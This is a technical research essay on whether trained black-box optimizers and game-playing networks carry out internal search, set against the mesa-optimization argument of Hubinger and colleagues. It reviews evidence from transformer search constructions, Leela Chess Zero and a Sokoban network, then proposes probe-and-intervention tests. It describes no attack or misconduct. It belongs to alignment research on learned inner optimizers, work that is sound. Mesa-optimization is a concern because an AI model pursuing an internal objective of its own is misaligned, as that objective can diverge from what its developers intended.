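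Finally, Hubinger and colleagues expect most models of their time to be networks of tuned heuristics, because developers use far more computation to train a model than to run it. Learned optimizers are an extreme case, since much of their appeal is how quickly they run.

### Compression, memory and reachability

Hubinger and colleagues make a separate argument that doesn't depend on training with many task instances. Training tends to favour simple models, and a search procedure can be much simpler to describe than the policy it produces. In their example, a network has to output the path through one long maze. A general method for solving mazes has a shorter description than a list of every turn, so strong enough pressure towards short descriptions could produce a maze solver even if the training data contained only that maze.

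This kind of pressure applies to learned optimizers, but as with the table of 121 entries, compression can produce either a rule or a search. The maze argument works because there is no known short formula for the path through an arbitrary maze. A short formula for good queries is more likely to exist when the functions are smooth and come from a narrow family.

Memory could make search easier to learn, because a model that can save intermediate results doesn't have to finish its computation before its next output. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect recurrent networks, and especially networks with an external memory, to be better candidates for mesa-optimizers. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* gives a mechanistic description of planning in a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. However, a Sokoban player sees the whole board and can work out the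 consequences of a move exactly, while a black-box optimizer would have to plan with guesses about the function.

By this reasoning, the recurrent networks of 2017 are better candidates for internal search than the transformers that replaced them, and the DNC, with its external memory, is a better candidate than the LSTM. If the extra memory had let the DNC learn a much better search, the gap between the two would probably have been larger than the small one Chen and colleagues found. This is weak evidence, though, because the LSTM might have had enough memory to learn such a search too.

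Training must also be able to reach a search procedure from its starting point. Gradient descent makes small changes that improve the loss, so it could miss an excellent algorithm if every partial version of it performs badly. Hubinger and colleagues call this requirement *reachability* and suspect it is a serious obstacle for search, because much of the procedure may have to be in place before performance improves at all.

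This is speculation, but internal search may be easier to learn in black-box optimization than in tasks where a partly learned search does no better than guessing, because each stage of learning could improve the queries a little. A rough prediction of the function's values could help a network even if it only used the prediction to adjust its step size. Scoring two regions instead of one would then be a modest further change, and so would scoring eight.

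### Search under a fixed amount of computation

Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, argues that the compression argument uses the wrong measure of simplicity. Vendrov uses "search" to mean evaluating candidates and returning the best, which Demski calls selection. The shortest program for a task often works this way, but program length doesn't measure how long the program takes to run. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it is impractically slow.

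Gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a computation whose size the designers have already fixed, rather than looking for the shortest program. Vendrov imagines a network with at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. If such a network uses operations to generate and score candidates, it can't use them for a better direct policy. So Vendrov expects training to produce something other than internal search, perhaps a diffuse bundle of heuristics.

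In the 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues say that penalizing a model's running time should disfavour mesa-optimizers, because it favours heuristics worked out in advance, during training. Penalizing the model's description length should favour mesa-optimizers. They also conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer.

Under a fixed compute budget, unlike a time penalty, training gains nothing by leaving layers idle, so search is a disadvantage only if it displaces more useful computation. It might not do so in black-box optimization with few inputs. Suppose a network estimates the value of each candidate as an average of past results, weighted towards nearer queries. Comparing 1,000 candidates with 100 past queries takes 100,000 distance calculations of a few operations each, which fits easily into one of Vendrov's 50 steps.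 The LSTM of Chen and colleagues probably had much less room for this kind of search, but a transformer with 200 million parameters has plenty.

Vendrov makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes, where no shortcut works as well as search. Random functions from a Gaussian process with a fixed length scale are more regular. They vary at a known rate, and their minima are easier to guess after a few well-spaced queries. Vendrov's argument therefore applies well to the functions that Chen and colleagues used, but less well to irregular ones.

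In the main reply, *What's General-Purpose Search*, Wentworth (2022) accepts that generating and testing whole plans is inefficient but argues that search need not work this way. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store notices that their calendar is the tightest constraint, finds a free slot, and then picks a shop near wherever they will be, without imagining hundreds of complete trips. Ignoring most constraints to solve an easier problem first is a general way of producing heuristics. Wentworth expects training on varied problems to favour general methods like this, together with a search procedure that can be given new goals, because solving a big problem often means solving smaller ones in the same way.

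Vendrov found much of this persuasive. In the comments, he called general methods for producing heuristics a strong argument for expecting inner optimizers that resemble A*, a path-finding algorithm guided by estimates of the remaining distance. He thought the argument about reusing search on smaller problems applied only to recurrent networks, and he still rejected the compression argument.

They still disagree about what kind of simplicity training rewards. Wentworth argues that a policy that needs fewer parameters leaves more parameters free to vary, so it takes up more of the space of possible weights and training is more likely to find it. Vendrov replies that gradient descent with weight decay favours small weights, which needn't correspond to short programs. He says that if large language models implemented short programs, we should be able to shrink them by a factor of 10 to 100,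 but their performance drops sharply after a factor of about two. Another commenter reports mathematics suggesting that the two kinds of simplicity may be related, and Vendrov agrees that this would matter a great deal if it held up.

Wentworth's reply applies less well to black-box optimizers than to general planners, because a learned optimizer has one kind of goal, a low function value, and choosing the next query doesn't obviously break down into smaller searches. His definition of search is also too broad to settle the matter, since it covers any process that takes in a problem from a wide class and returns a good solution. One commenter objected that this would include solving least-squares problems by inverting a matrix, which doesn't compare any options. A network that computed each query by formula might also count, if it worked on enough different functions.

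But Wentworth also says that generating and testing candidates is fine when a problem has few dimensions. Many black-box benchmarks have two to six inputs, so the crude search that he and Vendrov both consider inefficient could be practical here.

### Can a network express a search?

None of these arguments shows what real networks can learn. Showing that requires separate evidence for three claims: that some setting of the weights carries out a search, that a network can learn the search from recorded examples, and that a network will learn it when training rewards only low regret.

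The first claim is well supported. *Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies a task close to black-box optimization, in which a searcher explores a hidden tree with rewards at a few of its endpoints. Each time the searcher visits a state, it learns which states come next and receives a noisy estimate of how good that part of the tree is. It then chooses its next state from all those it has been offered but hasn't visited.

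They worked out the weights of a three-layer transformer that always visits the most promising unvisited state:

1. The first layer marks which states the searcher has visited and which it has only been offered.
2. The second layer finds the unvisited states and gives each one the value observed at its parent.
3. The third layer picks the state with the highest value.

This is a very simple form of within-step search. The network compares untried options by scores it assigns to them, although the task supplies the options and each score is a copy of a value already observed. A 12-layer construction carries out more elaborate strategies, including UCT, which works down the tree from the top and adds a bonus for rarely tried branches.

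The constructions use an idealized transformer with no layer normalization, attention that picks out positions sharply instead of spreading over many, and feed-forward layers that can compute any function of a single position. The transformer also has to be wider for longer searches. For 50 visits in a tree with two branches at each state, the three-layer version needs a width of 110 and the 12-layer version needs 726. Kim and colleagues stress that training may not find suitable weights even though they exist.

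Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, show how much depth helps. Their task is to find a path to a target in a network of points joined by one-way links. The searcher follows links forward and steps back when it reaches a dead end, which is known as depth-first search. A two-layer transformer can do this efficiently. Extra layers let it check, before each move, whether the target is within a certain distance. With $k$ layers, where $k$ is at least 3, the look-ahead distance is

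$$L = 1 + 2^{k-3}.$$

Five layers can look five links ahead, eight layers can look 33 ahead, and 12 layers can look 513 ahead. The distance roughly doubles with each added layer because each layer joins the stretches that the previous layer worked out. A short forward pass therefore limits look-ahead less than the number of layers suggests, at least when the input contains the complete list of links, which a black-box optimizer does not have.

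### Can a network learn a search from traces?

Kim and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers to imitate six search strategies, using 20,000 recorded runs on 200 problems. On new problems, the transformers found the best reward about as often and as quickly as the strategies they imitated.

The transformers matched their teachers' choices less closely than their results. Kim and colleagues gave each transformer and its teacher the same history and compared the probabilities they assigned to the next state. The match was close for strategies that choose directly among all unvisited states, but much worse for strategies that work down the tree from the top, such as UCT. Kim and colleagues suggest this was partly because the recorded runs left out the teacher's route down the tree, so the transformer had to work out the whole route in a single step. Some of the mismatch also came from randomness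 in the teachers, where the order of certain choices made little difference.

A network can evidently match its teacher's results without reproducing the teacher's decisions, let alone the comparison used to make them. ZeroShotOpt, which imitates Bayesian optimization, could be doing the same.

Kim and colleagues also tested language models. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from 2025, did no better on the hidden-tree task than choosing unvisited states at random, and it did worse with its reasoning mode turned on. They then fine-tuned it on recorded searches for a route from one paper to another through a network of academic papers, and its success rate rose from 26% to 50%. The rate was 55% when a hand-written UCT program made the choices for the fine-tuned model, but the uncertainty is larger than this five-point difference.

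Ma and Sojoudi prove that training can produce depth-first search, and they checked the proofs by computer. They trained a two-layer transformer on recorded searches of one small graph with its points relabelled in every possible way. Idealized gradient descent, with infinitely small steps, leads to a network that correctly searches any graph of the same size. In an experiment with 16 points, the trained network eventually made a correct move in all 64,325 test situations from 300 random graphs.

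Ma and Sojoudi made learning much easier to get this result. They fixed the first layer in advance, along with the part of the second that determines what information it passes on, and they chose the starting weights and the training graph carefully. The result also covers only a network that learns plain depth-first search, not the deeper networks that look ahead. At each step, the trained network moves to any neighbour it hasn't visited, or goes back if there are none. Like golden-section search, this rule searches across steps, and it never estimates which neighbour is the most promising. So even this proof doesn't show that gradient descent learns within-step search.

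### Will a network find a search by itself?

Chen and colleagues gave their networks no traces to imitate. The closest evidence on what such training produces comes from networks that learned to choose a move by training only on correct answers, without the steps used to reach them.

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, gave small transformers a graph, a starting point and a goal, and trained them to name the next point on a path to the goal. Ordinary random graphs rarely require looking more than a step or two ahead, and a network trained on them did badly on harder graphs. Saparov and colleagues then built a training set in which shortcuts didn't work and every look-ahead distance was equally common. A six-layer network trained on this set was almost perfect on every type of graph they tested.

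They also traced the internal computation. The network kept a set of reachable points for every point in the graph at once, and each layer merged these sets into larger ones. Ma and Sojoudi later used the same kind of doubling in their construction, but here gradient descent found it without being shown the steps.

A network can learn to search internally from answers alone if shortcuts fail. Saparov and colleagues had to design their training data carefully to achieve this, and larger graphs remained hard to learn even for larger networks. Nobody took comparable care with the functions used to train black-box optimizers. A decent rule of thumb probably does well on most of the random functions Chen and colleagues used, as it does on the ordinary random graphs.

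Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, is a more natural example. In a 2024 interview with Filan, Erik Jenner discussed evidence that its network uses information about future moves to choose the current one. Hubinger and colleagues had predicted that a network would plausibly have to do something like this to play chess well. But unlike the networks of Chen and colleagues, Leela's network learns from the results of a hand-written tree search.

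Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how deep a search a network can discover without help. They used star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a centre, and trained each network on a single branch length. The network has to identify the branch that ends at the target, and it gets no credit for a partly correct search.

A small transformer trained from scratch discovered strategies with up to three look-ahead steps. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, reached seven from a few examples in its prompt, with its written reasoning turned off. Models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. But models trained on five steps could handle up to eight, so they could carry out deeper searches than they could discover in training. When Xu and colleagues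 instead taught a model to write the steps out, it solved 20-step problems after 20 training updates.

*Thinking into the Future* (2026) also suggests that transformers can learn some look-ahead that ordinary training doesn't teach them. It introduces a training method that makes a transformer work through several future steps internally before it produces an output. This raised accuracy on standard Sudoku puzzles from 15% to 35%.

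These limits concern depth, but the simplest within-step search is broad and shallow. A network could score eight candidates in parallel and pick the best without a chain of dependent steps. Xu and colleagues found that larger models easily handled more branches and failed only when the branches were longer. Training on regret also rewards small improvements, since a slightly better query slightly lowers the loss. A one-step comparison of candidates therefore seems much easier to learn than planning several queries ahead, which a network would need to do if it estimated expected future regret by simulating the rest of the run.

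How a network outputs its query could also matter. The networks of Chen and colleagues output a single point, and their training signal is the slope of the function at that point. The slope shows which way to move the query a little, but not whether a different valley would have been better. If a network switched between two distant candidates according to their scores, the gradient would affect the switch mainly in the rare runs where the scores were nearly tied and the query landed between the candidates. This should make comparing distant candidates hard to learn.

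Geminiani and Klein's transformer doesn't have this difficulty, because it assigns a probability to every candidate on a list, and training can raise one candidate's probability and lower another's however far apart the two are. ZeroShotOpt's transformer can also shift probability between distant regions. These designs make it easier to learn to prefer one region to another, but a network could learn that preference directly from the history, without first estimating how good each region is.

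## Tests that could tell internal search from learned heuristics

A useful test for internal search has to check whether the network contains scores for untried points and whether its choice depends on them. The network's queries alone can't establish whether it scored two regions before choosing one, because a large enough lookup table could produce the same queries.

Researchers have run such tests on two networks that play games. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that plays Sokoban on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of the game, and runs three rounds of internal computation, called ticks, before each move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024)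 studied Leela's policy network, a 15-layer transformer that chooses a move in one forward pass. They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker network doesn't, because simple heuristics are less likely to solve these.

### Extra computation before a query

A network that searches should choose better if it has more internal steps before each choice, because it can score more candidates or improve their scores. A simple rule such as golden-section search should gain nothing from extra steps, because it needs only one addition and one subtraction to find the next point.

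Speed alone is weak evidence against internal search. Chen and colleagues' LSTM takes a fifth of a millisecond per query, which rules out a search as large as Spearmint's but leaves time to compare a few points.

The Sokoban network benefits from extra computation. Bush and colleagues made it stand still for the first five moves of a level, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation, and read its planned moves from its activations after each tick. The plans matched its later behaviour more and more closely. In training, the network began to solve more levels when given extra time at about the same stage as its plans became readable.

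However, a network that never compares candidates could also benefit from extra steps, by starting with one rough guess and improving it at each step. Researchers could separate the two cases by checking where the extra steps help. Comparing candidates should help most when two distant valleys look almost equally good, while refining a single guess should help about as much with one valley as with two.

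The method is also harder to apply to a black-box optimizer. A Sokoban player can stand still and harmlessly receive the same board again. If researchers fed Chen and colleagues' network its last point and value again, the input would look like a second evaluation of that point, and the network would issue another query. To apply the method, researchers would need to train a version with blank steps between queries.

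Researchers can read a transformer's provisional answer after each layer by applying its output stage to that layer's activations. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) did this with Leela and found that the chess rating of these answers rose from 351 at the input to 1,082 after layer 10 and 2,268 at the end. In an optimizer, a provisional query that moved gradually across the space would suggest refinement, while one that jumped between two valleys would be more consistent with comparison. However, a series of different heuristics could also produce jumps.

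### Scores for points that are never queried

If a network compares candidate points, its activations should contain scores for some of the points it rejects, especially the runner-up. A network that follows a rule only needs to represent the rule's inputs, such as the ends of an interval.

Both game networks contain information about moves they have not yet made. Jenner and colleagues trained a probe on Leela to predict the square the player would move to after the opponent's reply. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a randomly initialized copy of Leela. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes that received only the board.

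But these probes decode the line of play the network goes on to choose. They are good evidence of look-ahead, but they don't show that the network compares that line with others. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which they would call search.

A probe could mislead in two ways. It might calculate the score itself from activations that merely preserve the history. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on the raw history and on an untrained network. The network might also contain the score without using it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the main problems with probes, which detect correlations rather than causes.

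In later work on Sokoban, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that a similar network stores its plans in particular channels of its hidden state, with separate channels for each direction. Earlier probes had also put weight on channels that were only correlated with the plan. The researchers managed to push the player towards a different move 20.7% of the time using a probe, and 53.2% of the time by changing the movement channels directly.

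A continuous space also lacks the squares that made the probes easy to build. Each square on a board has its own activations, but an optimizer has no fixed place to store information about the point 0.73. The probe therefore has to take the point as an input:

$$\hat s(x) = \phi(x)^\top W h.$$

Here $h$ holds the network's activations, $\phi(x)$ is a fixed list of features describing the point $x$, and $W$ is a matrix learned in training. The chess probe has a similar form, with the activations of a second square in place of $\phi(x)$. Researchers would have to try several targets, because the network might score points by predicted value, expected improvement or something else.

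### Raising one point's score

To test whether a network uses encoded scores to choose its next query, researchers can raise the score of one untried point. If the network compares points, its query should stay where it is until that score becomes the highest, then jump to that point. If the network follows a rule, the score plays no part in the choice, so raising it should have no consistent effect.

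Bush and colleagues ran a version of this test on Sokoban levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the required direction to the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. The table gives the results for changes to the network's third layer.

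| Levels | Patterns from trained probes | Random patterns of similar size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player has a short and a long route | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box has a short and a long route | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns are an important control, because almost any large enough disturbance can change a network's behaviour.

Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each chess position, such as removing a piece, and copied the network's activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. Copying the square where the player's second move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the square where the first move would land and the square they had changed, the largest effect from any other square averaged 0.55.

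They also found an attention head that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Zeroing just one of the head's 4,096 attention weights lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect.

Neither experiment tests whether the network compares alternatives, but later work on both networks comes closer. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, collected 609 puzzles in which Leela gives two first moves about equal probability. Disrupting the square of one line's follow-up move often made Leela more likely to choose the other line, as expected if it compares the two lines. Cruz accepts that sophisticated pattern matching could also explain the results.

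The Sokoban evidence is more detailed. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a route hits an obstacle, negative activation spreads back along the route and removes it. When two routes are equally good, both are active at first, and then the slightly stronger one suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

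Taufeeque and colleagues interpret the strength of a route as a learned value and call the network a mesa-optimizer. The comparison between routes is hard to dispute, but the objective is less clear. Every move slightly reduces the player's reward, yet a route's strength doesn't reflect its length. The network tends to choose shorter routes only because they connect a box to a target sooner. It therefore compares candidates, but partly by which one connects first instead of by a score that measures how good they are.

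Applied to an optimizer, this test has a serious confound. The pattern that a researcher adds might mean "query this point" instead of "this point scores well", and would then move the query even if the network had never compared anything. Two checks would help:

- **Raise the score gradually.** In a network that compares scores, the query should jump at the moment when the raised score overtakes the winner's.
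- **Lower the winner's score instead.** The query should then move to the runner-up, although the researcher did nothing to that point.

A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. Large changes can put a network into states that never occur in normal use, as Sharkey and colleagues warn. A network can also find a good option and then output a different one. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 chess puzzles that one of Leela's intermediate layers solves but its final output gets wrong. The look-ahead mechanism worked normally in these positions, but later layers favoured safer moves. Steering the network away from this preference recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. An optimizer could similarly compare points in its middle layers, and a learned heuristic, such as staying close to the best point so far, could then override the result.

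### Functions unlike those in training

A network that searches should still optimize its internal objective well on unfamiliar functions, even if that objective no longer suits the task. For example, a network might be trained on smooth functions and tested on much rougher ones. If it searches for the point with the highest expected improvement, it should still find that point, but it will calculate expected improvement as if the function were smooth, so its queries may be poor. If it instead uses a learned rule that only approximated this score on the training functions, its queries should drift away from the score's peak.

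The Sokoban network can handle some unfamiliar levels. Bush and colleagues give examples of it forming plans on levels with extra boxes and targets, and revising its plans when walls appear or disappear. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their network only on 10-by-10 boards, but got it to solve a 40-by-40 level by strengthening the connections that extend its routes by a factor of 1.4. The same planning mechanism evidently works over much greater distances than those in training.

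Tests for internal search in an optimizer should measure how close each query is to the peak of a specific score that the network might be maximizing. Researchers should choose that score before seeing the results, because some score will always fit them afterwards. Regret is the wrong measure, since a learned heuristic can generalize very well and a network that searches can do badly if its surrogate is wrong.

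This test is still weaker than changing the network's internal scores. The calculation behind the scores could become inaccurate on unfamiliar inputs, which would make a real search look like a learned rule that had failed.

### Changes to the history

Researchers can also alter the history and see how the next query changes. Any competent optimizer reacts to its history, so a reaction alone doesn't distinguish search from heuristics. The most useful change would be a small one that reverses which of two distant points has the higher score. The next query should jump from one point to the other if the network compares them, but would probably barely move if the network follows a rough rule.

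Jenner and colleagues used a similar idea to choose their altered chess positions. They generated many small changes to each position and kept those that strongly affected Leela but hardly affected the weaker network, because they expected simple heuristics to miss such changes. To test an optimizer, one could keep changes that move the true peak of expected improvement but hardly affect the output of a much smaller trained network.

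A jump would still not prove that the network compares points, because a sufficiently detailed rule could produce one too. These histories are more useful as inputs for intervention experiments, because they show where a comparison would matter most.

### JEPA-PS

*JEPA as a Transferable Optimizer* (Debnath and Roy Choudhury, 2026) is the most direct attempt to find out what a learned black-box optimizer uses. Its system, JEPA-PS, tunes simple controllers for simulated tasks such as CartPole, where the controller has to balance a pole and can earn a reward of at most 500.

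An encoder turns the history into an internal summary, and a predictor estimates what the summary will be after the next trial. A decoder, $h$, turns the predicted summary $\hat s$ into the next set of controller parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{next}} = \sigma \, h(\hat s) + \mu + \text{noise},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the parameters tried so far.

Debnath and Roy Choudhury changed the history given to the network and measured the best reward it then found. On CartPole, the average best reward was 410.9 with the full history and 321.4 with only the best point. In a separate experiment with a smaller budget, shuffling the rewards among the points reduced the average by 37%, from 337.9 to 212.8, but in another experiment shuffling reduced it by only 17%. Replacing the rewards with their ranks or logarithms made almost no difference. On a continuous version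 of MountainCar, where a weak car has to climb a hill, none of these changes had a measurable effect.

So on CartPole, JEPA-PS seems to use more than the best point, and to depend more on the order of the rewards than on their size. But these results don't show whether it compares candidates. The table compares its responses with those of two hand-written methods, assuming that both methods take the history as a list of points and values.

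| Change to the history | JEPA-PS on CartPole | Golden-section search | Bayesian optimization with expected improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep only the best point | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Reassign the values to different points | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Replace the values with ranks | No real change | No change | Different queries |
| Shuffle the order of the list | No change | No change | No change |

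When its input is changed, JEPA-PS reacts in the same way as golden-section search, which never scores an untried point. A network that compares candidates with a rank-based surrogate could also react this way, so the result doesn't show that JEPA-PS uses a rule similar to golden-section search. Changing the input shows which information affects the query, but a search, $\arg\max_x a(x; D)$, and a learned rule, $\pi(D)$, can both depend on any part of the history $D$. They differ in the steps between input and output, which this method doesn't examine.

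JEPA-PS is also an awkward system for studying what training produces, because its training never rewarded good queries. The loss only compares predicted summaries with actual ones and sends no gradient to the decoder, which keeps its random initial weights. When Debnath and Roy Choudhury trained the decoder to reproduce the next parameters, the average reward on CartPole fell from 410.9 to 293.7. Shuffling the rewards in the training data made no difference to later performance.

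The network's summary may not help on every task. The researchers built a null model that ignores the network and samples around the mean of the history. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming task, the null model averaged 170.5 and JEPA-PS averaged 133.3 with the same starting points and random seeds, a difference well within the spread between runs. When the decoder received the same fixed summary regardless of the history, the score was 137.8. An earlier comparison had favoured JEPA-PS by 293.1 to 151.9, but 293.1 is also the paper's figure for a version with eight cooperating copies of the optimizer.

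The CartPole result is fragile too. The average of 410.9 and standard deviation of 178.2 are exactly what four runs at the maximum of 500 and one at 54.5 would give. The gap between the full history and the best point adds up to about 447 points over five runs, roughly what one more failed run would take off the total. Debnath and Roy Choudhury also found that a run's best reward often came from the random trials at the start, before the network had proposed anything.

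The results suggest that history helps more on smoother problems, where points closer to the best one tend to have higher rewards. But the correlation between smoothness and the benefit of history is 0.112 in the abstract and 0.738 in the text. The correlation between smoothness and sensitivity to the order of rewards is −0.024 in the abstract and 0.832 in the text, where it is based on only five tasks. The task-by-task results for the benefit of history agree with the text, but they cover only seven tasks, and the correlation falls to about 0.50 without CartPole.

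In the paper's other tests, linear probes could read recent reward trends from the network's summary, but these trends describe past points and don't score untried ones. On standard test functions, JEPA-PS came close to a hand-written method only on the simplest, a smooth bowl. When the researchers reversed the sign of the rewards partway through a run, performance fell to the level of random controllers, but a network that searches could fail in the same way if its surrogate mixed the old rewards with the new ones.

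### An experiment on one-dimensional functions

A small experiment could avoid most of these problems by using functions of one input between 0 and 1, drawn from a Gaussian process with a known length scale. Researchers could then calculate the exact expected improvement at every point for any history of evaluations, and compare the whole curve with the network's internal activations.

The network would be a small transformer that reads five random points and their values and outputs a single next query, $\hat x$. Its training loss would be

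$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_D\left[\mathrm{EI}(\hat x_\theta(D) \mid D)\right].$$

This is Chen and colleagues' expected-improvement loss for a single step. The curve would help train the network but would never be part of its input. The best possible network would always query the highest peak, whether it found the peak by comparison or by a rule. The network needs to output a single point, because if it output a score for every point on a grid, ordinary code would do the comparison.

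Researchers could check whether the methods work by testing them on two control networks. One would be known to search because it has built-in layers that score 64 points and choose the best. The other would run a simple rule, such as querying halfway between the best point and its more distant neighbour. Sharkey and colleagues describe tools that compile simple programs like this rule directly into a network's weights.

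The experiment would then have five steps:

1. Collect histories in which the curve has two distant peaks of similar height. Call the difference in height $g$.
2. Train the probe $\hat s(x)$ to predict expected improvement at untried points, and compare it with the same probe on the raw history and on an untrained network.
3. Raise the encoded score of the lower peak by a gradually increasing amount $\delta$.
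4. Return to the original activations and lower the higher peak's score by more than $g$.
5. Test the network on functions with a shorter length scale.

For steps 3 and 4, researchers need a change to the activations that affects one peak and leaves the rest of the curve alone. If the rows of a matrix $A$ contain the probe's weights for each point on a grid, the encoded curve is $Ah$. The smallest suitable change is

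$$\Delta h = \delta A^{+} b,$$

where $b$ is a narrow bump centred on the chosen peak and $A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$. If the probe can't represent such a narrow bump, the change will also affect nearby points, and researchers would have to check by how much.

Suppose expected improvement has a peak of 0.12 at 0.2 and a lower peak of 0.10 at 0.8. If the network compares the peaks, its query should stay near 0.2 until $\delta$ reaches about 0.02, then jump to 0.8. Across many histories, the $\delta$ at which the query jumps should match $g$.

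| Measurement | The network compares points | The network follows a rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe's accuracy at the lower peak | Well above both baselines | Close to the baselines |
| Raising the lower peak | Query jumps when $\delta$ reaches $g$ | Any movement is unrelated to $g$ |
| Lowering the higher peak | Query moves to the other peak | No consistent destination |
| Shorter length scale | Query follows the peak calculated with the training length scale | Query drifts away from that peak |

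Even a jump at the right moment could have another explanation. The network might have learned how strongly to prefer each region directly from the history, and these preferences might rise and fall with expected improvement. Researchers could check by probing for the predicted value $\mu$ and the uncertainty $\sigma$ separately and changing each one. The formula for expected improvement gives the effect of a small change:

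$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{EI}}{\partial \mu} = -\Phi(z), \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{EI}}{\partial \sigma} = \varphi(z).$$

In the earlier example, candidate A had $z = -0.2$ and candidate B had $z = 2$. Raising the uncertainty by 0.1 should add about 0.039 to A's score but only 0.005 to B's. This difference should appear if the network calculates expected improvement from $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but not if the pattern simply means "query this point". As a further check, a second network could learn to minimize the value of its next query. Its best choice would depend only on $\mu$, so changing the encoded uncertainty shouldn't move its query.

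If the query jumped at the predicted moments and changes to $\mu$ and $\sigma$ had the predicted effects, that would be strong evidence of within-step search with a represented objective. If the tests detected search in the control that searches but not in the trained network, a learned rule would be the more likely explanation, though the network could store its scores in a form that the probe can't decode. If the tests failed on the control too, we could conclude nothing about the trained network from them.

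Researchers should repeat the experiment with several random seeds, since different training runs might produce different procedures. They should also try bumpier functions with more inputs, where comparing candidates is probably more useful. Evaluating a full grid quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, but the tests need only the few highest peaks of each function, which ordinary optimization code can find.
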